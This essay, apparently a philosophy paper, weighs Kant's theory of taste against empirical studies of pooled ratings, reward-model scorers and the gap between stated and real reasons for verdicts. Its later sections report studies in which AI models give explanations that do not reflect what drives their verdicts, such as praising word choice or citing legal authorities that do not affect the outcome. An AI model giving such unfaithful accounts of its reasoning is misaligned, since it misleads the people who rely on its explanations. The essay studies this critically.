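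Their figures don't support quite so much. The 30 per cent measures leniency, the tendency of some people to give nearly everything five stars, and not private taste in particular books. The remaining 66 per cent or so mixes private taste with noise, and nobody can separate the two because the users did not rate the books twice. Goodreads users also choose what they read, so the ratings seldom record what a lover of crime novels thinks of a sonnet sequence. Averages can still be reliable despite so little agreement. Once leniency is removed, the average of about 300 such ratings would have a reliability of 0.94, the same as the average of 25 readers in the example. That average would predict fairly precisely how other users of the same kind would rate a book on average, although a single user's rating would be a very poor guide.

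Among users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, differences between books accounted for 7.7 per cent of the variance, about twice as much as in the full sample. Matherne would expect this if people acquire a common sense through exposure to works of art. But these users may also have learned from one another's reviews what a good review is supposed to praise.

### Kant's average man and averaged faces

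The "normal idea" in §17 of the *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment* is an average of a thousand men's bodies, not of people's verdicts, and Kant considers it merely correct. He compares it to the *Doryphorus*, a statue of a spear-bearer by the Greek sculptor Polycletus that later artists called "the rule" (5:235). Kant thinks a human figure must have correct proportions and also visibly express moral qualities such as goodness of soul, purity, strength or repose to reach what he calls the ideal of beauty (5:235).

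Psychologists can now carry out Kant's thought experiment. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman used a computer to blend photographs of students' faces. People found composites of sixteen or thirty-two faces more attractive than the individual faces were on average. Kant could still be right that the average face is merely correct, even though it pleases more than most real faces do. A face without faults could please more than the typical face, which has one or two, and still be less beautiful than the most beautiful ones.

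Blending changes a face's proportions, but it also smooths the skin. The same problem arises with voices. Bruder and colleagues report that people in one study preferred blended voices to most of the individual voices, but the blended voices also sounded smoother, and a later study did not find the same preference.

David Perrett, Keith May and Sakiko Yoshikawa tested the proportions more directly in *Facial Shape and Judgements of Female Attractiveness* (1994). People preferred the average shape of the most attractive women's faces to the average shape of the whole set, and they liked a face even more when the differences between the two shapes were exaggerated. British and Japanese participants had the same preferences. The most attractive shape is therefore not the average one, which supports Kant's distinction between a correct face and a beautiful one.

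However, it does not support his reasons for the distinction. Kant thought that a face departs from the average by being characteristic of one person, and that exaggerating what is characteristic produces a caricature (5:235n). Perrett and colleagues improved on the average by moving every face in the same direction, without needing individual character or moral expression. They calculated that direction after raters had picked out the most attractive faces. Researchers can thus use pooled verdicts to construct a face that people like better than the average. However, attractiveness is not what Kant means by beauty, and participants may have been reporting an attraction that he would exclude.

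Averaging readers' ratings doesn't necessarily favour average poems. If every reader rated the strangest poem in the set highest, it would also have the highest average. But the average rating resembles Kant's normal idea in that it cancels whatever is peculiar to each reader, as superimposing the figures cancels whatever is peculiar to each man. The resulting ranking of poems may differ from every contributing reader's ranking.

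### Where agreement and disagreement come from

The statistics do not justify equating shared taste with what Kant calls common sense, or private taste with the agreeable. They measure how widely people share a pleasure, not whether it comes from free play. Most people like sweet things, for example, but that pleasure is still only agreeable in Kant's sense.

People may also agree because they have seen the same things. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) describes an experiment on symmetry, one of the features people most reliably like. Four-year-olds and adults both paid more attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. The adults may have come to like symmetry because they had seen it so often. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports a similar explanation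 by Vessel and Nava Rubin for why people agree more about real scenes than about abstract images. A picture of a beach means much the same to most people, but an abstract pattern may remind each person of something different.

Exposure can change taste quickly. Carbon describes an experiment with the Prado's copy of the *Mona Lisa*, which has much brighter colours than the yellowed original in the Louvre. People usually dislike the copy at first, but after examining it for ten minutes, participants gave higher ratings for artistic quality to versions that looked more like it. Participants who had examined the Louvre version preferred versions that looked more like that one. If everyone had grown up with posters of the Prado copy, their average rating might have favoured it just as dependably.

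Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, points out that preferences among faces appear early in life and that people from different cultures share them. Fashion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. But if these preferences evolved because they helped people choose healthy mates, the agreement comes from something quite unlike free play.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Kant would say that it may come from error, because someone who dislikes a poem may have misread it or resented its author. Repeating the ratings does not remove an error that the person makes every time. A man who resents a poet's politics will give her poems low scores this week and next week, and the researchers will count his resentment as private taste, or as shared taste if most readers resent her politics too.

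An experiment quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* shows how hard it can be to tell who is mistaken when readers disagree. In 1975 a writer named Ross retyped *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's National Book Award-winning novel, and submitted it to publishers under another name. The editors at Houghton Mifflin admired the style but rejected the book because "it doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". They may have missed what the prize jury saw, the jury may have been impressed by Kosinski's name, or both groups may have read the novel carefully and had different tastes.

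Changing the conditions under which people rate *Steps* might help settle this, whereas more ratings alone would not. Researchers could give the novel to readers who have never heard of Kosinski, tell half of them about the prize, and ask all of them to reread it a month later. If only those who knew about the prize admired the book, its reputation would explain much of the praise. If readers who didn't know about the prize still disagreed after carefully rereading the book, private taste would be a more likely explanation for their disagreement, although Kant could still say that some of them had judged badly.

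## Models trained on pooled ratings

A trained scorer learns from people's verdicts, which researchers often collect as choices between two works instead of marks out of seven. A reader choosing between two poems doesn't need to decide what counts as a 5, so differences in leniency no longer matter. Choosing is also quicker. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), five people took about 11 seconds to choose between two paintings and 27 seconds to rate one. But a judgment of taste is about a single thing, and a reader can pick the better of two poems without finding either beautiful.

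### From choices to scores

A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each poem a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing poem A over poem B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

The logistic function converts the gap between two poems' scores into the chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. If the scores are equal, each poem has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring poem a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score would change none of these predictions, so the scale has no point above which poems count as beautiful.

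The scorer is usually a neural network that takes in a poem and produces a score. Researchers train it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare poems A and B, and 60 choose A. If the scorer gives A a probability *p* of being chosen, the penalty to be minimized is −60 ln *p* − 40 ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is 69.3 if the poems have equal scores (*p* = 0.5) and 98.4 if *p* is 0.9. It is lowest, at 67.3, when *p* is 0.6, which means A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

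### Division and doubt

Two different groups of raters can produce the same gap. Suppose 60 of the 100 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Or suppose all 100 are unsure, and each has a 60 per cent chance of picking A each time they are asked. Both groups give A about 60 votes, so training produces a gap of about 0.41 for both. In both groups, two raters picked at random agree 52 per cent of the time. Telling the groups apart would require asking the same people again. All the divided raters would repeat their choices, but only about 52 per cent of the unsure ones would.

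On Kant's account, it matters whether raters are divided or unsure. Divided raters have each reached a verdict and may think the others should agree with it, while unsure raters have no settled verdict for anyone to agree with.

Divided tastes can also form a pattern that no set of scores can represent. Suppose a third of readers rank a sea poem first, a sonnet second and a comic verse third. Another third rank the sonnet first, then the comic verse, then the sea poem. The rest rank the comic verse first, then the sea poem, then the sonnet. Two-thirds of readers prefer the sea poem to the sonnet, two-thirds prefer the sonnet to the comic verse, and two-thirds prefer the comic verse to the sea poem. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three poems the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores might think readers found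 the poems equally good, though every reader had a favourite.

Small gaps can have large effects when a scorer serves as a reward model. If a writing model is trained only to get the highest possible score, it will write poems like A every time, even though 40 of the 100 raters chose B. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) similarly worry that when people like two responses about equally, reward models may still score them differently and so train other models to overvalue one.

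### Other ways to pool verdicts

Researchers can also train models to predict something other than a pooled score. Each alternative answers a different question:

| What the model predicts | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| A pooled score | Which of these poems would more raters choose? |
| The spread of ratings | How much will people's ratings of this poem differ? |
| One person's ratings | How much will Anna like this poem? |
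| A chosen panel's verdicts | Which poem would these particular judges prefer? |

Jang, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Modeling, Quantifying, and Predicting Subjectivity of Image Aesthetics*, use two photographs to show why the spread of ratings is worth predicting. Both average about 5.92 out of 10, but ratings of one cluster around that figure, while ratings of the other range across the whole scale. They trained networks on a large collection of photographs from an online photography site. The best predictions of the average rating correlated at 0.72 with the true averages, but the best predictions of the spread (the standard deviation) correlated at only 0.33 with the true spreads. Pombo and colleagues found that people, too, are much better at estimating the average of their own ratings than the spread.

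If each person rated a photograph only once, even a perfect prediction of the spread in ratings could not show whether people disagreed with each other or were individually unsure. The curve that Jang and colleagues fit to the ratings has only one peak, so it cannot show a split between admirers and detractors. They found more than one peak in the ratings for only about 5 per cent of the photographs, so this limitation may seldom matter for pictures of that kind.

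Predicting one person's ratings is harder than it sounds. Bethi and colleagues used 477 paintings that five people had each rated from 0 to 10 for beauty and for liking. One kind of model learned from about 140 of a person's own ratings. Another learned from the average ratings of the other four people. Both then had to predict that person's ratings of paintings they had not been trained on. A further model learned and predicted the average of all five people's ratings. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings:

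| | One person, from their own ratings | One person, from the other four | The average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract paintings | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Liking, abstract paintings | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Beauty, representational paintings | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Liking, representational paintings | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The personal models did slightly better on three of the four measures and slightly worse on the beauty of representational paintings. Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individual preferences is not feasible with this much data. But these five people may still have had considerable private taste. An average of four people's ratings contains less noise than one person's, so the models trained on other people's ratings had cleaner data, which may have made up for learning the wrong people's taste. The average of all five was much easier to predict,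 as expected if averaging largely cancels out private taste and noise.

With enough data, a personal model would suit what Kant calls the agreeable. If a man is content to say that Canary wine is agreeable to *him*, a model that predicts which bottle he will enjoy next would serve him well. It might be less helpful to someone who wants to educate their taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (Dwivedi, 2025) cites a field experiment in which personal recommendations made people use a service more but reduced the variety of what each person consumed. If Matherne is right that people need exposure to many works to judge autonomously, a model that keeps offering Anna sea poems may leave her less able to judge a sonnet.

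A compromise is to train one scorer for each type of reader, such as the two groups in *The Reader is the Metric*. The lay group cared about readability and richness of language, while the expert group cared more about how a story develops its themes, varies its rhetoric and changes in feeling. A scorer trained on both groups' pooled ratings might weight these features in a way that neither group does. Separate scorers would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide which one to use.

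### Choosing the judges

A developer can instead choose raters for their taste. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, compares training on human preferences to Hume's idea that a consensus of "true judges" could set a standard of taste, and describes the training as "industrializing" that standard. The comparison is apt only if raters are chosen this way, because thousands of people who happen to be available are just a sample of the public.

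For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) selected eleven annotators who had passed a test in criticising creative texts, and gave them eight hours of training. The annotators practised on fifty examples with agreed scores and discussed where they differed. They then scored pieces of writing from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of pieces only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one and the scores differed by at least a point.

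This procedure gives a scorer clear verdicts to predict, but some of the agreement comes from the procedure itself. The training taught the annotators to apply the same standard, and the selection then removed many of the pairs on which they still disagreed. The remaining verdicts are good evidence of what this panel prefers when its preference is clear, but weaker evidence that other careful readers would agree.

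No pooling rule can produce the agreement that Kant says people demand when they call something beautiful. Even if a developer kept only the pairs of poems on which all raters agreed, their agreement would not show that the next reader was wrong to prefer the poem they rejected.

### How well scorers predict verdicts on writing

Scorers can learn one community's preferences fairly well. For *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues collected pairs of stories from Reddit, each labelled with the story people preferred. They trained scorers on 43,827 pairs and tested them on another 2,480. A Bradley–Terry scorer and a scorer that gives its verdict in words each picked the preferred story 78 per cent of the time. The best general-purpose model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73 per cent of the time. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) describes using the same test and presenting each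 pair in both orders, to guard against models that favour whichever story comes first.

Ying and colleagues found that scorers did much worse at matching their panel's verdicts on 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. They had removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that a scorer couldn't succeed just by spotting bad grammar or favouring longer pieces. Four reward models that output a single score chose the text the panel preferred 52.7 per cent of the time on average, barely better than chance. Fourteen general-purpose models did about as well, at 53.9 per cent. Three reward models that write out their reasoning first averaged about 65 per cent, and the best of them reached 81.8 per cent in English.

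Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches models to detect objective errors. That may be true, but part of the gap between 78 and 52.7 per cent has a simpler explanation. Fein and colleagues trained and tested their scorers on the same kind of verdicts. The reward models that Ying and colleagues tested had learned from other people's verdicts, often on other kinds of text, and one was built for mathematics. These models might have been just as bad at predicting Reddit's favourites.

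The average of 52.7 per cent also needs some caution, because two of the four models have the same published English results in seven of eight genres, probably through a copying error. The most extreme results come from very small samples. One scorer got two of the eleven Chinese poetry pairs right (18.2 per cent), and another got nine (81.8 per cent).

The Reddit result has a different weakness, which Ying and colleagues point out: votes on the site also reflect popularity and timing. Fein and colleagues say they corrected for bias in the pairs, but a vote still doesn't show why someone liked a story. A scorer could reach 78 per cent by learning that Reddit's readers enjoy a twist ending. Both studies date from 2025, so later models may do better on either test.

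### Scorers where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models predict people's preferences less well when people disagree. They took 500 pairs of responses to the kind of open-ended requests people send to chatbots, and had 25 people compare each pair. They also used GPT-4o as a judge to score the responses. The difference between its scores for the two responses in a pair had a correlation of 0.24 with people's average preference, but only 0.03 for the 325 most disputed pairs. For the most successful reward model, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17.

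Some of this drop would occur even with an excellent scorer. When people split almost evenly, the average preference is close to zero for every pair, and its small variations are largely due to chance. If a large population were split exactly 50 to 50, samples of 25 people would typically be off by about ten percentage points, and no scorer could predict in which direction.

A correlation is also an indirect test of the researchers' worry that reward models give different scores to responses people like equally. A scorer that gave such responses nearly equal scores would be doing what the researchers want, but its correlation on these pairs might still be near zero. A better test would be whether the gaps between the scores shrink as the raters' votes approach an even split.

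The results for all 500 pairs are more worrying, because that set includes pairs on which people largely agreed. Most of the reward models had correlations below 0.25 with these raters' preferences, even though they had learned from human preferences. Jiang and colleagues also calculated scores from how predictable each response was to an ordinary language model, and these had correlations of up to 0.46.

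### When models agree with one another

If scorers from different companies ranked the same works alike, that might suggest they had found something more than the habits of one group of raters. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured such agreement in October 2026, using songs and music videos by fourteen K-pop girl groups. The models compared works by the same group two at a time, without seeing titles or sales figures, and the researchers turned the choices into rankings.

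They measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The 28 versions of video models, from five families, agreed substantially about every group's videos, with *W* ranging from 0.47 to 0.77 across groups. Among six versions of audio models from two families, *W* ranged from 0.14 to 0.43. Six unrelated rankings would produce a *W* of about 0.17 on average by chance, so the audio models agreed modestly about some groups' songs and not at all about others'.

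The 28 video models are not independent judges. Many are larger and smaller versions of the same model, or one model with its reasoning turned on and off. Wang and colleagues also found strong agreement between model families, but different companies may train their models on much of the same material. Every model also received instructions to consider the visual concept, camerawork, styling and editing, which gave them a common standard. Their ratings can confirm one another only if the models don't all make the same mistakes, but models that learned from the same pictures may well do so.

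The video models' agreement also did not extend to the audio models. Wang and colleagues compared the video models' combined ranking of each group's work with the audio models' ranking of the same songs. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.48, and only one was statistically significant. The two rankings can differ because a good video can accompany a dull song, but the mismatch suggests that the models were not simply recognising famous songs. The video rankings correlated positively with YouTube views, though the strength of the correlation varied between groups.

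Researchers also disagree about whether models *write* alike. Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the results fell into two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, alongside pickpockets, glaciers, candles and many rarer images. They also object that nobody collected metaphors from people for comparison, and people may favour the river too. This criticism doesn't affect the results on scorers. Neither study establishes why the river is so common, though reward models are a plausible cause, since training for the highest score favours whatever most raters like.

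### What kind of judgment a score is

Suppose a scorer gives a new poem a higher score than an old one. The natural reading is that people similar to the original raters would probably prefer the new poem. We can test this prediction by asking some of them. In Kant's terms, it resembles applying an aesthetically grounded logical judgment, such as "roses in general are beautiful", to a rose that nobody has seen yet. The score is not a judgment of taste, even though it is about a single poem.

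The comparison with roses is imperfect in two ways. People can say what a rose is, but they may not be able to say what high-scoring poems have in common. The verdicts behind a score may also not have been judgments of taste. Karim asked 117 people to rate texts by four AI models for clarity, tone, conciseness, originality and prose quality. A single underlying factor accounted for 63 per cent of the variation, and clarity and prose quality contributed almost equally to it. Karim infers that people do not separate beauty from usefulness in such texts. The texts explained an economic concept, asked a manager for a meeting and compared holiday plans, so people had good reason to value their usefulness. Even so, a scorer trained on these ratings would not predict judgments of beauty in particular.

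Karim also asks whether anyone can judge the output of a tool with disinterest. Kant's example of a palace suggests that they can. A palace is useful to the people who live in it, but a visitor can still ask whether merely looking at it pleases. A reader can ask the same about a paragraph written by a machine. *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics* (Servana, 2026) argues that Kant's theory best explains how AI-generated art can evoke genuine aesthetic responses. Both points are about people judging what machines make, and neither addresses judgments made by machines.

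Dwivedi denies that a machine can make a judgment of taste, and answers "a resounding no" to the question of whether artificial intelligence could take part in the mental activity that Kant describes. This is mainly because AI systems do not feel anything, and so cannot take disinterested pleasure in a thing. Dwivedi is writing about image generators, but the argument applies equally to scorers. On Kant's account, a judgment of taste rests on the judge's own pleasure, so a scorer cannot make one if it feels nothing. Dwivedi assumes rather than proves that AI systems feel nothing, but the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks that a scorer makes judgments of taste, because an accurate score is no evidence of pleasure.

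Dwivedi's other reasons are weaker. One is that AI systems always work towards an end, such as reducing an error, and are therefore "beset by interests". But an interest in Kant's sense involves the judge's will, and Dwivedi also says that these systems have no desires. A system without desires cannot have such interests. The error that training reduces matters to the engineers, who may want to sell the scorer. Another reason is that the systems follow algorithms instead of reflecting. This shows that a scorer applies some rule, but not that the rule is a determinate concept of beauty, which a person could use to prove that a poem is beautiful.

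A defender of scorers can accept that they feel nothing and reply that a predictor can be useful without feeling. A thermometer does not feel cold, but people can use it to decide whether to wear a coat. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, provide some support for this reply. They asked three general-purpose models, among the most advanced in June 2025, to rate the beauty of 347 photographs that people had already rated. The models' average ratings were about 1.4 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale, but they rose almost one for one with people's. Individual people also differed more from one another than from any of the models.

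In that last result, the models' ratings were like an average of people's ratings, but slightly higher. An average is usually closer to each person's rating than another person's rating is, and the average human rating was even closer than the models' ratings were. The result therefore does not mean that the models have better taste than people.

In the same study, people tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen when they looked at pictures they found beautiful. The models mostly did not show this pattern, and instead reported less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures. This shows that a model can predict average beauty ratings well even when its description of the accompanying sensations is wrong. The answers don't reveal whether a model feels anything, because it can produce plausible answers about a body it doesn't have.

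How close a scorer comes to making Kant's demand for agreement depends on what that demand is. If Guyer is right that the demand is a prediction about ideal circumstances, a scorer comes closer to making it. But the scorer has learned from tired, hurried and biased readers as well as attentive ones, and it feels no pleasure on which to base its prediction. If Ginsborg and Allison are right that the demand is a norm, a scorer falls further short, because it has learned only which poem people chose. A 60 per cent chance that the next reader will choose poem A does not imply that the reader ought to choose it.

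A publisher with five thousand manuscripts can therefore reasonably use a scorer to decide which to read first, if its past predictions have been good. But it would be a mistake to count the score as another reader's vote. If a hundred raters disliked a certain kind of poem and a scorer trained on their choices ranks a new one low, the score is only indirect evidence of what those hundred would say about it. An editor who loves the poem has a reason to reread it, as Kant's young poet had when the public disagreed with him. If the editor still loves it, low scores from more scorers trained on the same choices would add almost no evidence against it.

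## Whether people and models can state the grounds of their verdicts

An editor who loves a poem that a scorer ranked low may want to know why it did so. Many models can write an explanation, and most readers can give one too, but explanations serve different purposes. Suppose a woman calls a poem about snow beautiful "because the last line is so short". She may be offering:

- a causal report: the short line is part of what made her like the poem, and she would have liked it less with a longer one
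- a proof: anyone who agrees that the line is short must agree that the poem is beautiful
- a pointer: a friend who notices how suddenly the poem stops may come to enjoy it too

Her remark about the short last line can be wrong about why she likes the poem and still help her friend enjoy it. Perhaps she likes the poem because her daughter read it to her, but her friend listens for the short line and is delighted by it. Either way, the remark doesn't prove that the poem is good, since plenty of bad poems end with short lines.

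Kant rules out only proofs of beauty. He expects critics to point things out (§34, 5:286), as Isenberg and Sibley did after him, and his theory requires people to know something about what causes their pleasure. Someone who claims everyone's agreement must suppose that no interest produced her pleasure, although she may be wrong (§8, 5:216). On Guyer's account, she reaches this view by eliminating other possible sources of the pleasure. That would be hard if people's stated grounds (the reasons they give for a verdict) often differed from their operative grounds (the features that in fact change it).

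### Giving reasons before choosing a poster

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed five posters to 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. They all rated the posters and then, believing the experiment was over, chose one to take home.

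Of the 21 students who had written about their studies, 20 (95 per cent) took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64 per cent). About 25 days later, an experimenter reached 40 of the students by telephone and asked whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a scale where 0 was the average, the students who had given reasons scored −0.26 for satisfaction and the others scored 0.26.

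Wilson and colleagues think that the good points of a humorous poster, such as a captioned cat, are easier to put into words than those of a Monet. Almost nobody in the group that gave no reasons wanted a humorous poster, but the students who wrote down their reasons gave about twice as many for liking one as for disliking it. Their ratings then closely followed what they had written, with an average correlation of 0.93. At home they presumably stopped analysing the poster and just looked at it, and their earlier taste returned.

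If this is right, the students' reasons poorly described what had first made them like or dislike the posters, but then helped to cause a new verdict. Giving a causal report can therefore make it true. The explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that students who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than those who chose one in the other group (−0.10 against 0.23), even though both had chosen the same kind of poster. These subgroups were small, so the difference may be chance.

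Knowledge of art seemed to protect students from the effect of giving reasons. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings at 5.56 out of 9, compared with 7.39 for those who did not. Among students who had taken more courses, the ratings were 6.50 with reasons and 6.25 without. This contrast was only marginally significant, but it fits Matherne's view that people need practice to judge art for themselves.

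The poster experiment is a single study of 43 women, so it is weak evidence. In the most similar study, *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed their reasons for liking strawberry jams agreed less with experts than students who did not. This supports the general idea, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same research group. It is also less relevant to Kant than the poster experiment, which compares people's choices with their own later feelings. Kant would not accept that experts' verdicts show which jam or poem a person ought to prefer.

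Wilson and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people concentrated on their feelings without explaining them, and this did not disturb their attitudes in the same way, so their study doesn't show that all reflection on a pleasure is harmful. They also suggest that people can explain why they like a can opener, because the few plausible reasons are probably the real ones. In Kant's terms, people judge a can opener by its purpose. A painting offers far more possible reasons and has no purpose to narrow them down.

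### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two women's faces in each of fifteen pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent), and in at most 26 per cent when their later remarks were also counted. How similar the two faces looked did not affect how often people noticed.

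Most people explained the choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had switched found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as ordinary ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. For example, one man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair, which can't be what caused his choice. Other people evidently remembered something of their real reasons, because their explanations fitted only the original photograph. One of them praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held.

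Johansson and colleagues consider the more radical possibility that people also invent their ordinary explanations. The experiment does not establish this, because someone who makes up a reason in a strange situation may still give the true reason in a normal one. But it does show that detail and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true.

Later experiments, some of them led by Hall, found the same behaviour with sounds, textures, tastes, smells and political opinions. Whether people really fail to notice the switch is more doubtful. In one of two experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, 41 people compared colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They objected at once in 56 per cent of these trials. Adding the switches they identified afterwards brings the figure to 92 per cent. Their pupils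 widened when the wrong picture appeared, even if they said nothing.

Ten participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. In the second experiment, 23 people compared faces, and the total was lower, at 72 per cent. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which may explain part of the original result.

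This is good evidence that many people notice the switches and keep quiet, but it has some weaknesses. Participants identified the switches only after the researchers had told them about the trick, so some may not have noticed them until then. Wider pupils show surprise or effort, not necessarily awareness. The researchers also asked people which photograph they thought had received the higher rating in a competition, not which one they found beautiful. Kant would regard their answers as guesses about other people's verdicts.

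The dispute over whether people noticed the switch matters more for self-knowledge than for explanations. People who missed the switch mistook invented reasons for their own. Those who noticed it but explained the wrong picture anyway still knew what they had chosen, but their stated reasons were no more accurate. In both cases, someone reading only the explanations can't tell which ones report the cause of a choice. The explanations may still be useful for pointing out features of the photograph, such as the woman's dark hair.

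Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same trick on people who compare texts for pay. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI-written answers to each of several questions, then explained each choice while looking at only one answer. Four times, each participant was shown the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91 per cent of these switches. One had preferred an answer saying that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

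Some of these people may have noticed the switch and said nothing, since 40 per cent showed some sign of awareness. The result means that a company can't check a verdict by asking the rater to justify it and seeing whether the justification sounds sensible. It doesn't show that the verdicts themselves are wrong, because companies that collect verdicts don't normally switch them.

### A model's account of good writing

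Models can write much longer explanations than most raters do. A reasoning model writes a train of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) studied the traces of one such model, DeepSeek R1, and then tested whether its scores depended on the qualities it praised.

Moëll first gave the model thirty texts in six tiers. The top tier held openings of novels by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Kazuo Ishiguro, Virginia Woolf and James Baldwin. Below it came literary journalism, news reports, blogs, social media posts and posts from anonymous forums. The model put 24 of the thirty (80 per cent) in the right tier, and averaged 79 per cent over five repetitions. These scores are weaker evidence of taste than they seem, because the tiers are also different kinds of publication, and a model could place a news report correctly without being able to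 tell whether it was well written.

According to Moëll, the traces express a fairly consistent view that good writing shows deliberate craft, depth and a distinctive voice, and is more than free of errors. They also frequently praise "precise vocabulary" and "word choice". To find out what affected the scores, Moëll took five famous passages, by Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and rewrote each in six ways. One version replaced unusual words with common ones, and others made the rhythm uniform, removed imagery, flattened the author's voice or broke up complex sentences. The last version combined all these changes. The original passages scored 9 or 10 out of 10. The table shows how many points the changes cost on average, with results from a second model, QwQ:

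| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1, five runs | QwQ, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the sentences lowered DeepSeek R1's scores almost seven times as much as simplifying the words did. Moëll concludes that the model's stated reasons only partly match its scoring. The large effect of sentence structure fits its praise of craft, but the small effect of vocabulary does not fit its frequent mentions of word choice.

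The effects also varied by author. Flattening the voice lowered the score of the Woolf passage by 5.7 points but that of the Orwell passage by only 0.4, while simplifying the sentences lowered the score of the Fitzgerald passage by 6.2. Sibley would expect this of descriptions of art, because a feature that makes one passage good may matter little in another. A model's explanation that voice matters could therefore be correct for the Woolf passage but wrong for the Orwell one.

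Moëll edited the passages by hand, and some edits were more drastic than others. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, the simpler-vocabulary edit replaced "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger" and dropped a few closing words. The generic-voice edit replaced nearly the whole passage, including its vocabulary. A larger change may count against a passage more simply because it is larger. The model's praise for precise words also doesn't imply that they affect its verdict as much as sentence structure does. The gap between the model's stated grounds and those that affect its verdicts is real enough to investigate further, but its size depends on how one edits the text.

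Five passages are also too few to support a general claim about literature. Scoring each one five times shows how consistent the model's scores are, but not how it would score other authors. QwQ's results are even less reliable. Making all the changes together lowered its scores less than flattening the voice alone did, although an error had left one passage out of the average for voice.

In its traces, the model also named the author or work for six of the original thirty texts, all in the top two tiers, and it moved essays by Joan Didion and Orwell up from journalism to literature. Reputation may have raised these scores, but it can't explain everything, because the heavily rewritten passages lost more than half their points. Still, a model that recognises Morrison may not lower its score for a few plain words. Moëll tried to separate the effect of reputation from that of the writing itself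 by composing unfamiliar passages in the style of the five novelists. These scored 1.5 points lower on average, which could mean either that fame raises scores or that the imitations were not as good as the originals. Good but little-known writers would make a better comparison, and testing human readers would show whether people respond to the changes in the same way.

### When a model's reasons make no difference

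*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a similar gap in law. The researchers asked seven models to decide legal questions and name the statute or precedent behind each verdict. They then replaced the authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts of each case the same, and tracked the verdict through the model's internal activity. The models named the right authority in at least two-thirds of their answers, and in all of them on some tests. Replacing the authority changed the verdict in 0 to 22 per cent of cases in one set of questions about precedents, and in 30 to 77 per cent of cases from higher courts.

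A model's explanation may be true even if its verdict stays the same when the statute changes, because the facts might support the same result under another law. But citing a statute implies that it matters, so a model whose verdict never depends on the statute has given a misleading reason. In matters of taste, by contrast, Kant thinks the spectator is right to keep his verdict on a play whichever critic's rules his companion quotes. He would be at fault if he cited those rules as the reason for his verdict.

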